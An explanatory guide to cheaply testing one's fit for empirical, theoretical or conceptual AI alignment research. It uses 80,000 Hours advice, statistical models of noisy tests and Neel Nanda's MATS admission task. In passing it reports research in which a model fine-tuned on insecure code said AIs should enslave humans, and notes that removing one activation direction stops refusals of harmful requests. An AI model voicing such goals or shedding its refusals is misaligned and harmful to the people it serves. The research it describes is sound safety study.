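# Cheap tests of personal fit before committing to an alignment research direction

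## The choice of direction and the ladder of tests

AI alignment research is the effort to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend, and to notice when they do not. *AI safety technical research*, from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, sets out the worry behind this work, which is that a capable system might aim at things people do not want and make plans to get them. Some researchers train and probe AI models, some prove theorems, and some write arguments about systems that do not exist yet. Newcomers often have to lean towards one of these kinds of work before they have done much of any.

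### Three kinds of work

The easiest way to tell the jobs apart is to ask how anyone would find out that a result is wrong. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research this way in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* to work out which parts AI systems could safely take over. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, researchers can test a hypothesis by experiment or check each other's mathematics. Neither check is available when someone must judge conceptual research, so people can only think about it, argue and come to a view.

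For someone choosing a direction, it helps to split normal science into empirical work and theory, because running experiments and proving theorems are very different day to day. *Empirical work* is alignment research whose claims can be checked by experiments on AI models. *Theory* is alignment research whose claims can be settled by mathematical proof. *Conceptual work* is alignment research whose claims neither experiments nor proofs can yet settle. These categories don't sort people by talent. Carlsmith points out that Einstein's relativity was a giant conceptual leap but still falls under normal science, because predictions and mathematics could test it, so a taste for big ideas does not by itself point to conceptual work.

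*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) is an example of an empirical project. The team gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole and didn't mention it. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers. Much of the work was ruling out less interesting explanations. The team trained comparison models on secure code, on data that taught the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and on the same insecure code with the user openly asking for it. None of these models behaved similarly, so the team suspected that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself. Other groups have since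 produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice and risky financial tips.

*What is it like doing AI safety work?* collects interviews with ten researchers. Alex Turner, who has done both theory and experiments, reported about six hours of coding on an experimental day, one of reading and one or two of conversation. Ethan Perez described a whole project: a month of reading and talking to settle on an idea, one to six months of building and running experiments, and another month to finish and write up. The interviews are old (one dates from early 2022), and the coding hours are the most outdated part. *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project*, from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, advises people on a 30-hour project to leave all the coding to AI and spend their time choosing experiments. But the work still follows a cycle of experiments. Anthropic,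 the AI company, describes work on fixing alignment failures as a slow round of proposing a method, running the experiment and checking that the fix holds on unfamiliar inputs.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) is an example of theory applied to AI. It studies AI debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right and a human judges. One debater, Alice, defends a claim by breaking it into smaller claims. The other, Bob, picks one of those to dispute. They repeat this until the remaining claim is one a human can judge. Suppose the original claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 are wrong. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have a slightly better than one-in-four chance of catching a lie. But if Alice says that exactly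 50 papers support the claim, a single wrong one would overturn it, and Bob would have to check all 50. The paper proposes new rules that let Bob win by showing that Alice's case is this fragile.

Li and colleagues measure fragility with a number, ρ, which is 4 when Alice claims two-thirds of the papers. They prove that if every step stays within ρ, Bob catches a lie over d rounds with probability at least (1/ρ)^d. Repeating the debate about ρ^d times, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, makes Bob nearly certain to catch it. They also prove that no scheme that can only query human judgement, without assuming anything about its structure, can succeed with substantially fewer than ρ^d queries. A reader can check these results by working through the proofs, without running a model.

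In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor with a background in statistical physics describes the daily work during two weeks at the small Berkeley nonprofit. The Center supplied small problems suited to that background. People met regularly to deal with whatever had blocked them, and spent much of the day arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard. In the interviews, Turner describes splitting theory days about evenly between reading, writing and thinking. MATS, a ten-week research fellowship, tells applicants that theory usually has a longer time horizon than empirical work, and expects many theory fellows to keep refining their results after the programme ends.

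A conceptual project might start from the question of what very capable AI systems will want. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, begins with three rival answers: reward itself, a patchwork of habits that reward happened to reinforce, or almost any long-term goal. It proposes that all three rest on the principle that training keeps whatever motives lead to the behaviour it selects for. Watching models in training cannot show which answer is right. As the author explains in a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, systems that behave identically in training can act very differently afterwards, depending on their motives. But an objection from another writer, Habryka, did change how the author presented the model. Habryka had pointed out that it leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives.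 The author concedes this in the follow-up but still defends the model as useful, especially in the short to medium term.

Justin Shovelain, who ran a strategy organisation called Convergence, gave the interviewers a breakdown of a week close to this sort of work: a day of reading, a day of email and paperwork, one or two days of discussion, a day or a day and a half of thinking alone, and half a day of thinking aloud with a colleague. A beginner in such a week gets little firm feedback, because a weak argument may go unchallenged for months, whereas an experiment can fail overnight and a proof can break at a particular line. Carlsmith thinks humanity has a poor record of judging conceptual research, with persistent disagreements, though people in philosophy often agree on which work is good even when they disagree about the answers.

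A topic can start as one kind of work and later involve others. Carlsmith counts the original 2018 proposal for AI debate as conceptual. Li and colleagues now prove theorems about debate, and other groups have run debates between language models to see whether a weaker judge picks the right answer more often. A single project can also combine kinds of work. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) prove that for wide enough neural networks with random weights, one can estimate the average output with less computation by analysing the weights than by running samples through. They also tested the method on networks 256 units wide, where it beat sampling by a factor of over 100 in some cases. But whether a theorem matters for safety is a conceptual question that a sound proof does not settle. *ARC's research agenda*,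 a LessWrong critique of the Alignment Research Center, calls the mathematics solid and its bearing on safety unclear.

Job titles make the distinction even less clear. 80,000 Hours groups mathematical and conceptual research together as "theoretical", and the MATS theory track includes both. Anyone applying for a theory role should ask whether the work consists of writing proofs or essays.

### What a test of fit can reveal

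80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* defines personal fit as how well a person can expect to perform, if they work at it, compared with the typical person in the field. The EA Forum wiki entry *Personal fit* instead divides a person's productivity by that of the other candidates likely to take the job, which is a harder standard when the applicants are strong. Fit deserves attention because output varies so much between people. 80,000 Hours cites a study of several fields in which the top tenth of contributors made about half the contributions and the bottom half made only about 15%. Part of that gap is luck, since two equally able researchers can pick questions that turn out to differ in difficulty.

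The words "if they work at it" also mean that a person's current level is only part of the answer. A software engineer will probably outdo a mathematician on a first machine-learning project, mostly because of what each did for the previous five years. 80,000 Hours suggests that rate of improvement, compared with people of similar experience, is probably the better guide to long-term success. Measuring that rate takes at least two comparable attempts, or one long enough to compare the person's early and late work.

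Fit also depends on willingness to do the work hour after hour. 80,000 Hours observes that people picture a professor lecturing in tweed and overlook the hours alone with papers, grant applications and admin. Students can push through a subject they dislike and still get good grades, but few people can keep that up for 10 or 20 years. The interviews are useful here because the researchers' likes and dislikes are so specific. Perez enjoyed writing something by day, running it overnight and finding the result in the morning. Scott Emmons disliked the finishing work, such as getting font sizes right in figures and keeping settings consistent across experiments. John Wentworth, a theorist, disliked being stuck on one problem for a long time, which even someone good at theory may find unbearable.

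However, early boredom is weaker evidence of poor fit than it seems. 80,000 Hours warns that enjoyment can come after expertise, so someone who hates their first week of programming may dislike it mostly because they can't program yet.

### Why not simply introspect?

Most people begin by asking themselves what they feel drawn to, which 80,000 Hours regards as a poor guide because people have little chance to develop good intuitions about careers. A chess grandmaster can trust a hunch about a move after playing many similar games and seeing what worked. But people make major career decisions only a few times in their lives, the results take years to arrive, and the job market changes in the meantime.

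80,000 Hours also cites a large review of hiring methods, in which unstructured interviews, the method it considers closest to going with one's gut, were among the weaker predictors of job performance. This evidence is indirect, and weaker than the argument from slow feedback, because it concerns interviewers judging strangers, and people know far more about their own history than an interviewer learns in an hour.

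Career quizzes are little better. Many sort people into six interest types and recommend matching jobs, but the match only weakly predicts performance. Some also don't account for whether the jobs are available. In 2020, a British government quiz recommended lock-keeping or professional boxing to many people, although Britain has about 1,000 professional boxers. Six types meant to cover every occupation can also hardly separate someone who should run experiments on language models from someone who should prove theorems about them.

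Introspection is useful once someone has tried the work. 80,000 Hours accepts that a gut feeling can contain information such as "I'm not excited by this project". After two weeks of doing the work, that feeling is evidence about willingness to do it, but beforehand it is mostly a reaction to the image of the job.

### The ladder

80,000 Hours recommends cheap tests instead of introspection. These are activities that take hours to weeks and help a person learn about fit before committing months or years. It arranges them as a ladder, quickest first, and suggests reconsidering the options after each rung. It warns against mistakes such as applying for a master's degree to try out economics without first reading a textbook.

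| Rung | Time |
|---|---|
| Read about the work, and ask a language model what the job is like | 2–5 hours |
| Talk to someone who does it | 2 hours |
| Ask a friend for an outside view | 2 hours |
| Talk to three more people in the area and read one or two books | 20 hours |
| Do a relevant project | 1–4 weeks |
| Take an internship, trial post or place in graduate study | 2–24 months |

All the reading and talking takes less than 30 hours. It can correct a false picture of the job and rule out an option, but it reveals little about skill because it involves no research. The project is the first test that does. The last test is a much larger commitment, but it is still a way to judge fit. The Alignment Research Center usually takes visiting researchers for ten weeks, and most of its team joined that way so that both sides could judge the fit. Such a stint can also produce real research.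 *Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley, Tan and colleagues, first reported the insecure-code result, and Daniel Tan worked on it as a MATS fellow.

All the rungs below the last, including a full four-week project, take about five weeks of full-time work in total, or roughly 2% of the four to six years that 80,000 Hours estimates for a doctorate. Students can do useful research during a doctorate and leave if it goes badly. But 80,000 Hours also warns that people easily become tied to a topic they are not confident in, and that it is hard to tell beforehand whether a supervisor will be any good.

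Much of the usual advice skips quick tests. The forum post *Can/should we define quick tests of personal skill* criticises advice such as "major in X" or "see whether you can get into graduate school", arguing that by the time students reach the classes that really test their ability, it is late to change course. The same criticism applies to 80,000 Hours, which lists as one sign of fit for theory whether a person could have got into a top-ten doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science.

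The ladder is a general tool for choosing among careers, and its one-to-four-week project is short for research. Perez's three phases take three to eight months in total for a single empirical paper, and theory tends to take longer. AI has sped up the coding since then, but a project of a few weeks may still cover only one phase. Someone who spends those weeks building an experiment that a mentor designed will learn about building experiments, but very little about choosing the question or being stuck in the third month.

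## How much a noisy test is worth

Someone who finishes a four-week project learns something about their fit, but the result also depends on the problem they picked, the help they got and luck. How much the result should count depends on the test's *validity*, the correlation (r) between test scores and later performance. r is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. 80,000 Hours gives 0.33 for the short graded work samples that employers set. No method in its table of hiring tests exceeds 0.42, so a test with r = 0.5 would be unusually good.

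### From a score to an estimate of fit

The usual model assumes that fit and test scores are both normally distributed (bell-shaped) and measures them in standard deviations from the average, so about two-thirds of people lie between −1 and 1. If r is the correlation between score and fit, the best estimate of someone's fit after a score of z is r × z. The score accounts for a share r² of the variance in fit, so the remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²).

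If a test's correlation with true fit is r = 0.33, the best estimate for someone who scores one standard deviation above average, better than 84% of people, is that their true fit is 0.33 standard deviations above average, or about the 63rd percentile. The standard deviation of their true fit is 0.94, down only slightly from 1 before the test, and the 95% range runs from about the 6th percentile to the 98th. They have a 64% chance of being better than the typical person in the field. Someone who scored one standard deviation below average still has a 36% chance.

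A noisy test can help someone choose well without giving a precise estimate, as long as the better option comes out ahead a bit more often than it would by chance.

### Choosing between three directions

Suppose someone finds empirical work, theory and conceptual work equally promising, tries each once, and picks the one with the highest score. The highest of three independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3/(2√π), or 0.846. *A Formula for the Expected Value of the Maximum* (DasGupta, 2021) derives this classic result from a more general formula. Each standard deviation of score predicts r standard deviations of fit, so the expected gain over picking at random is 0.846r, which is 0.28 standard deviations at r = 0.33 and 0.42 at r = 0.5. A gain of 0.28 would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 61st.

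At r = 0.33, the direction with the top score is still the person's best only 46% of the time, against 33% for a blind pick. The average top score rises with the number of directions to choose from. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the integral for this average for any number of draws, and multiplying that average by r gives the gain.

| Directions tested | Average highest score | Gain at r = 0.33 | Gain at r = 0.5 |
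|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.846 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.163 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

A person with three equally promising directions doesn't have to test all of them. DasGupta's formula allows each option a different spread, and an untested direction has a spread of zero because its estimate can't change. At r = 0.33, testing one direction is worth 0.13, testing two is worth 0.22, and testing all three is worth 0.28, so the third test adds only about 0.05.

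### When the choice is unlikely to change

The *value of information* is the expected improvement in a decision from learning a test's result before deciding. After some reading and a few conversations, most people already prefer one research direction, so testing another helps only if the result could change that preference.

Suppose the tested direction starts d standard deviations behind the favourite. The test will move the person's estimate up or down by an amount that nobody knows in advance, with a standard deviation of s. For someone who starts with the full uncertainty of 1, s equals r. They will switch only if the estimate rises by more than d, and their gain is then whatever is left after making up the gap. If it rises by less, or falls, they stay where they are and gain nothing. Averaging over all possible results gives

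value = s·φ(d/s) − d·Φ(−d/s)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of a point. The chance of switching is Φ(−d/s). The first term adds up the rises in the estimate that lead to a switch, and the second subtracts the gap d for each of those rises. The same formula applies to a direction that starts d ahead, except that a bad result then changes the choice. Decision analysts call this expression the unit normal loss integral, and *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions* (Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2023) traces it to Raiffa and Schlaifer in the 1960s.

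| Gap d | Chance of changing the choice (r = 0.33) | Value at r = 0.33 | Value at r = 0.5 | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 22% | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.009 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0001 | 0.004 | 0.08 |

A gap of half a standard deviation, roughly the distance between the 50th and 69th percentiles, cuts the value of the weaker test (r = 0.33) by a factor of 14. The person would need a score 1.5 standard deviations above average to change their mind, which happens about one time in fifteen. The gap also makes accuracy matter much more. Raising r from 0.33 to 0.5 increases the test's value by half when the directions are level, but more than quadruples it when one is half a standard deviation behind.

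Bickel (2008), *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, gives an example of how people misjudge the value of a noisy test. An oil company expects a well to earn $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and can buy a seismic survey for $2 million. The survey's results correlate 0.5 with the well's true value. If the company is risk-neutral, the survey is worth only about $0.8 million, because the company would drill anyway and most survey results wouldn't change that. Perfect information would be worth almost $4 million, and someone who valued the survey at half of that, to match the correlation, would conclude that it just covers its cost. This shortcut works only if drilling and not drilling look equally good before the survey.

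All of this assumes that the person multiplies the score by r before acting on it. Suppose someone's new direction starts half a standard deviation behind, and they take their score at face value, switching whenever it is above 0.5. They will switch 31% of the time. At r = 0.33, they will end up on average 0.04 standard deviations worse off than if they had never taken the test. This loss is about four times what they could have gained by multiplying the score by r first.

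### Good fits who score badly

A test this noisy will discourage many people who would have done well. Among people whose true fit is in the top tenth, about 27% score below the median at r = 0.33, compared with 50% if scores were random. At r = 0.5 the share is still 16%.

Conversely, about 27% of people who score in the top tenth have below-median fit, and only about 23% are also in the top tenth for fit. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2015) describes the general pattern, in which people at the extreme of a predictor are seldom equally extreme on the outcome. For example, the average NBA basketball player is about 6'7", but many thousands of taller American men don't play in the league.

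Someone who wrongly carries on with a direction keeps getting evidence about it and can still change course, but quitting after one bad project ends that evidence. A poor first score is therefore a good reason to try something else next, but a weak reason to rule the direction out for good. 80,000 Hours likewise advises against reading too much into a few early failures.

### What repetition buys

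For expert opinions on someone's chances, 80,000 Hours recommends averaging five or more predictions. Averaging also works for tests, within limits. If k tests each correlate r with fit and c with one another, their average has a validity of

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

If three tests each correlate 0.33 with fit (r) and 0.5 with each other (c), their average correlates about 0.40 with fit. Someone choosing among three directions that look equally promising beforehand could run three such tests in each instead of one. This would raise their expected gain from 0.28 to 0.34 standard deviations, for three times the work. The share of people in the top tenth for fit who score below the median would fall from 27% to about 22%.

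The improvement is modest because tests that correlate 0.5 with one another share much of their error. If three projects have the same mentor, fall in the same month and cover similar problems, a bad mentor or a bad month will hurt all three. Even an unlimited number of such tests would only reach 0.47, while three tests with unrelated errors would reach 0.52.

So a second test should differ from the first in whatever might have distorted it, such as the mentor or the type of problem. Suppose two directions start level, and someone then scores one standard deviation below average on a test of one of them. That direction is now 0.33 behind. Another test of the same kind, whose scores correlate 0.5 with the first, is worth only about 0.003. A test with unrelated errors is worth about 0.02, or six times as much. While directions are still level, it's better to spread tests across them. Three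 similar tests of a single direction are worth 0.16 in total, compared with 0.28 for one test of each of three directions.

### If the assumptions fail

All these numbers depend on fit being bell-shaped, unrelated from one direction to the next, and fixed. None of this is quite true.

Research output is highly skewed, and Lee and colleagues warn that their method can mislead when normality fails. An alternative is to treat the logarithm of output as normal. If the top tenth of people produce half of all output, as in the study that 80,000 Hours cites, then picking the best scorer of three at r = 0.33 raises expected output by about 38%. That percentage may be a better measure of the test's value than a gain of 0.28 standard deviations.

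Overlap between the directions reduces the gain from testing. A person who is good at one kind of research is probably better than average at the others too. High scores in all three are encouraging about research as a whole, but only the differences between them help with the choice. *Selection for Multiple Jobs from a Common Applicant Pool* (Johnson, Zeidner and Scholarios, 1998) describes a 1959 model by Brogden in which ability that helps equally in every job contributes nothing to deciding who should do which. In the paper's simulations, based on US Army test data, recruits' predicted performance after assignment was just as good with this common component removed from the scores. If a person's fit in each of the three directions correlates 0.5 with their fit in the others, and the tests' errors are unrelated, the gain from testing all three drops from 0.28 to about 0.14.

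### When ability grows with practice

Improvement with practice is the most serious problem, because a short test measures people as beginners. In *High-stakes psychomotor ability assessment*, two groups in a military selection programme took an aircraft-tracking test six times. They improved by 1.80 and 1.25 standard deviations in total, and by 0.66 and 0.53 between the first and second attempts alone. Tracking a target is very different from research, but if research skills improve at all similarly, a fair test would compare a first attempt at a proof with a first coding project rather than a fifth.

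Equal practice doesn't help if people improve at different rates. If half the variance in eventual ability comes from differences in growth that an early test can't detect, r falls from 0.33 to 0.23, and the gain from testing three directions falls from 0.28 to 0.20.

Rate of improvement is a useful guide to fit if these differences are usually large, but it isn't clear that they are. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, an analysis of more than 612,000 interactions between chemistry students and an online course, found that students differed strongly only in what they knew at the start. Their rate of learning was nearly independent of how well prepared they were in mathematics. If research were like that, an apparent difference in improvement over a few weeks would be mostly noise.

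How well a test predicts later performance also depends on the type of task. *Genetic associations with learning over 100 days of practice* compared people's pre-test scores with their results in the first practice sessions. The correlations ran from 0.40 to 0.80 on perceptual speed tasks, but were around 0 and −0.20 on two of the memory tasks. We have no reason to expect the same r for experiments, proofs and essays.

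Computer scientists study a more extreme version of the problem, called "improving bandits", in which each option gives a larger reward the longer someone has practised it. *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2024) includes a case with two options that improve at exactly the same rate for the first half of the available time, after which only one keeps improving. Any test in the first half gives the same result for both, so it can't help someone choose between them, however carefully they score it.

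The problem gets worse with more options. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum, Garicano and colleagues, 2025) describes cases with k options where most flatten out and one keeps rising. Nobody can find the good one without spending a long time on each, and in the worst case the best possible strategy earns only on the order of 1/√k of what it would have earned by knowing which option was good. The loss grows with the cube root of k instead of the square root if every option shows progress early, reaching at least a tenth of its final level in the first 1% of the time and following the same square-root curve or better after that.

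Some kinds of work may show no progress at first. Blum, Diana and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Model for Grit in Pursuing Ambitious Ends*, model a choice between a steady option and one that yields nothing for an unknown period and then improves. A test shorter than that period shows no progress whether success is a month or ten years away. Theory probably fits this pattern more than empirical work does, since a beginner can get a small experiment running in days but may take much longer to prove anything new.

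In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed data on more than 34,000 top performers in science, music, sport and chess. Among international-level junior athletes, 82% never reached that level as seniors, and 72% of international-level seniors had not reached it as juniors. Nearly 90% of the athletes who competed at international level did so only as juniors or only as seniors.

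Noise alone can produce numbers like these, so they don't prove that early results are useless. In the normal model at r = 0.33, 87% of people in the top tenth for either score or fit are in the top tenth for only one of them. International athletes are much rarer than one in ten, so the overlap that Güllich and colleagues found would require a correlation higher than 0.33.

Their other main finding is that, among adults at the highest levels, those with the best peak performance had tended to do worse early on than those just below them. This is harder to explain by noise, which can shrink a positive correlation but can't turn it negative. One explanation they propose is "search and match", the idea that trying several disciplines helps people find one that suits them. Consistent with this, the world-class performers had practised more in other disciplines when young. But these results compare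 the best in the world with the nearly best. Among young people and those below elite level, who include most people choosing a research direction, they found that better early performance generally predicts better later performance.

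## Short projects in empirical machine learning

Empirical work takes the least time and money to try of the three directions. Small AI models are free to download, many experiments on them finish within minutes, and a beginner can usually tell without help whether the code ran. Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's team for mechanistic interpretability, the study of AI models through their internal workings. When a reader of his *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025) asked how long to spend comparing research agendas before learning the basics of one, he replied that a weekend on a small project would probably teach people much more about whether they want to do the work than reading papers and thinking about it. He made an exception for people whose main question is which agenda would do the most for safety, because trying things out helps less with that.

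### Scoping the project

The first step is to identify which doubt about fit the project should test, since different doubts need different projects. Someone who has never run an experiment may wonder whether they can get one working at all, and could test one hypothesis about a well-studied result. A software engineer already knows they can get an experiment working, but may doubt whether they can stand a week in which nothing makes sense. The engineer would learn more by exploring some odd behaviour in a model without starting from a hypothesis, because Nanda finds that researchers often spend over half of a project working out what is going on.

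The question also has to be answerable in the time available, and beginners are bad at choosing such questions. Nanda advises them to extend a published paper or get an idea from a mentor. For example, they could build on a finding by some of his former MATS fellows that removing a single direction from open models' activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) can stop the models from refusing harmful requests. Repeating this on another model is fairly easy because the original data can be reused, but finding a direction for another concept is harder. For a more open-ended project, Nanda suggests exploring the models from the insecure-code experiments, or trying every available method on a model trained to hide a secret word. He warns beginners against large training runs and highly technical methods.

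Fixing the hours in advance stops a disappointing project from taking a month and makes it possible to compare two projects fairly. Time spent learning the basics should be counted separately. Nanda allows up to a month for this, for people who already know some Python and introductory machine learning. A month of full-time study is more than ten times as long as a 12-hour project, but someone who skips it will mostly learn which basics they are missing rather than whether the research suits them.

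Before starting, the person should write down what would count as evidence against fit. Nanda tells researchers to keep track of which claims they made before seeing the results, because explanations are less impressive when they come afterwards. This applies to judgements about oneself too, since it is easy to blame the research problem after a bad week. The evidence has to be about the person, such as "after eight hours I still couldn't think of a next experiment", rather than about the hypothesis, such as "the method didn't work on the new model". It also helps to decide beforehand how much a bad result should matter. For example, the person might move empirical work down the list only after two bad projects with different judges.

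The project should end in a write-up that someone competent reads. Nanda warns that novices often become confident in a research direction well before they learn to recognise bad ideas, so their own judgement of the work is weak evidence of its quality. The write-up should include the failed attempts and some randomly chosen examples of the data, because otherwise the reader sees only the best parts. The novice can usefully ask the reader how the work compares with that of other people with the same experience. Nanda suggests approaching researchers who are likely to have time over the most famous ones.

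### What to record

In *My Research Process*, Nanda lists truth-seeking, prioritisation and moving fast as the most important mindsets for research. A short log kept during the project can provide evidence about all three.

Speed is the easiest to measure because it is the time between asking a question and seeing a result that bears on it. Nanda thinks someone exploring with quick experiments should aim for a new plot every few minutes and stop to consider alternatives before running anything that takes over half an hour. Speed matters to mentors partly because it is hard to teach. Arthur Conmy, who leads applied interpretability at Google DeepMind and supervises fellows, says in MATS's *Summer 2026* listing that fast execution is highly important and that he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to execute fast from scratch.

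The log should also record what the person did after an experiment failed. Nanda's rule of thumb for early projects is to change approach after two hours of learning nothing, and he thinks it's fine to pick another problem after two or three dead ends. Beginners can err by clinging to their first idea or by dropping ideas so quickly that they never learn to get unstuck. A negative result does not count against the person. Nanda thinks well of people who publish careful negative results, and poorly of those who make their results look better than they are.

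A run of negative results need not mean that someone is a poor fit for research, as one researcher's posts show. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* describes several short projects from a sabbatical. For one of them, the author adapted code from a paper on how language models use trigonometry to add, to test whether they multiply in a similar way. Some other projects from those months produced useful output, but the ones in this post gave mostly negative results. By the time of the sequel, *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)*, the author was a MATS fellow working with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The sequel's title replaced "Failed" with "Minor" because readers had objected to calling such results failures.

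Nanda recommends spending at least an hour reviewing what worked in each project, what didn't and what to do differently. Looking for specific mistakes is probably a better way to judge improvement from one project to the next than giving each an overall grade, which would be very noisy. For example, if a reader's main criticism of the first project was that it ignored a simple alternative explanation, the researcher can check whether the second project ignores one too.

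Finally, before hearing anyone's verdict, the person should write down whether they want to continue, because praise or criticism will affect how they remember the work. It helps to be specific about which parts they liked, since a rating out of ten would not show that someone enjoyed building the experiment but dreaded interpreting it.

### Nanda's admission task

Nanda uses a project of this kind to choose the MATS fellows he supervises. In the round that closed in August 2025, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. They then sent him a write-up with an executive summary, which they could spend up to two extra hours on. General learning beforehand didn't count towards the limit. Applicants could pick a problem from a long list he suggested, and he encouraged them to use AI tools, which MATS bans from applications unless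 a particular test or form allows them.

His ideal application teaches him something new. The applicant states a hypothesis, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains the result clearly. He looks for clear writing, technical skill, truth-seeking, scepticism, pragmatism and good taste, by which he means choosing interesting problems and making good decisions. He does not interview applicants. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* quotes a comment in which he says that his admissions depend heavily on the work task and use quite different criteria from those of other mentors.

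About 32 applicants go on to a paid, five-week online exploration phase. For the first three weeks they work part-time, reading, going to talks and doing small research projects with each other. For the last two weeks they work full-time in pairs on a research sprint. The roughly eight people with the best sprint projects continue to a 12-week in-person research phase. A version of this selection dates back to at least the winter of 2023–24, when, according to MATS, Nanda's candidates took a month-long remote course ending in a sprint that informed his decisions.

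Nanda says that he tries to assess people's potential, not just what they have already done, but that the process is still "super noisy". Using the previous section's model as a rough guide, if sprint results correlate 0.33 with fit among the 32 people, the eight who continue should raise their estimate of their own fit by an average of 0.42 standard deviations relative to the group. The 24 who don't should lower theirs by only 0.14, or 0.21 if the correlation is 0.5. Being turned down is weak evidence of poor fit because it happens to three-quarters of the group, all of whom had already done well on the first task. Sprint participants are also scored in pairs, so each person's result depends partly on their partner.

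Applicants don't need experience in the field to do well on the task. In MATS's eighth cohort, five of Nanda's eight fellows had done very little interpretability before. As of the August 2025 round, his four most recent cohorts included nine current or recent machine-learning doctoral students, seven undergraduates, five former software engineers and two quantitative traders. Without knowing how many people from each background applied, we can't say which group had the best chance.

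Nanda reports that the median participant rates the exploration phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. These participants had chosen to take part, and they were rating how useful the phase was to them, not how accurately it measured their fit. In the eighth cohort, five people who got no further with Nanda found other MATS mentors as a result of taking part, and he helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. Some unsuccessful applicants have told him that they enjoyed the application task so much that it convinced them to pursue a research career.

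Nanda warns that some people find the competition in this phase very stressful. The phase also has little structure, with one mentor for more than 30 people, which he says works very well for some and poorly for others. Someone who does poorly in it may still do good empirical work in a team with closer supervision.

The second 2026 round kept the same format. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) lists about 32 places in a five-week exploration phase, this time in February and March, and about eight in a 12-week research phase starting in June. But Conmy also planned to interview people from the sprint whom Nanda didn't take on, which gave them a second chance to impress a mentor.

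Nanda has become more pessimistic since mid-2024 about fully reverse-engineering models. MATS's *Neel Nanda* page describes a pragmatic approach that uses whatever tool suits the problem, including simple methods such as reading a model's written reasoning, changing parts of it and seeing what happens. A beginner can try this without first learning more specialised techniques.

### What 12 hours can't show

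*Research taste* is skill at choosing questions, designing tests of them and knowing when to drop them. Nanda defines it more broadly, as the intuitions and judgement researchers use in any decision without an obvious right answer. He thinks talent matters, but that people mostly learn taste from experience, much as a neural network learns from data. A researcher may find out within hours whether an experiment was well designed, but can wait months to learn whether the project was a good idea. *A model of research skill*, which draws on interviews with Nanda and other researchers, likewise suggests that research gives worse feedback than programming or running a startup.

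Nanda sorts research skills by how quickly feedback arrives, which gives a rough guide to what a 12-hour project can reveal.

| Feedback arrives within | Skills | What 12 hours can show |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes or hours | Writing and debugging experiments, interpreting a single result | Quite a lot |
| Days | Exploring without getting stuck, writing up results | Something, from one attempt |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment, knowing when to change direction, spotting bad ideas without trying them | Very little |
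| Months | Coming up with good research ideas | Almost nothing |

A 12-hour project usually involves only one choice of problem, which the person may have taken from a list, so a good result could reflect either good taste or luck. The project is better evidence of taste in smaller decisions, such as whether the person thought of the simplest alternative explanation and ran an experiment that could rule it out.

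Nanda tells beginners not to worry about research taste at first, yet he looks for it in applications. This makes sense for a mentor with about eight places, who gains from taking people who already have some research taste. But for the applicant, a poor mark for choice of problem mostly reflects inexperience and shouldn't count for much in deciding whether to continue. Experienced researchers from other fields should be careful too, because Nanda finds that taste often transfers badly and can come with unhelpful habits.

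People can get more evidence about their taste by making predictions. Nanda suggests guessing what a mentor will advise before asking, and guessing a paper's methods and results before reading them. He recommends this as a way to learn, but the guesses can also be scored. It takes many guesses to learn much from the score, since someone who is right 60% of the time in the long run could easily get anything from 8 to 16 out of 20. The wrong guesses are probably more useful than the score, because the person can ask what the mentor noticed that they missed.

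Doing more projects is another way to test research taste. Once people have finished a few small ones, Nanda advises working in sprints of one or two weeks and switching to something new after each, unless the project is going really well. Someone who did two-week sprints for three months could choose up to six problems and see how each turned out. They would learn much more about their taste than from one three-month project, but three months is too long for a cheap test.

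### Other ways to try empirical work

Course exercises, replications and weekend sprints reveal different things from a project like Nanda's.

| Test | Time | Who sets the question | What it mainly reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course exercises | A day to several weeks | The course | Whether someone can learn the tools and likes using them |
| Replication | 1–5 days | The original paper | Technical skill and care |
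| Weekend research sprint | 2 days | The organisers or the team | Pace, and willingness to start before feeling ready |
| Solo project like Nanda's | 12–20 hours | The person, or a list | Ability to run and explain a small investigation |
| Sprint in pairs | 2 weeks | The pair | Changing course, and working with a partner |

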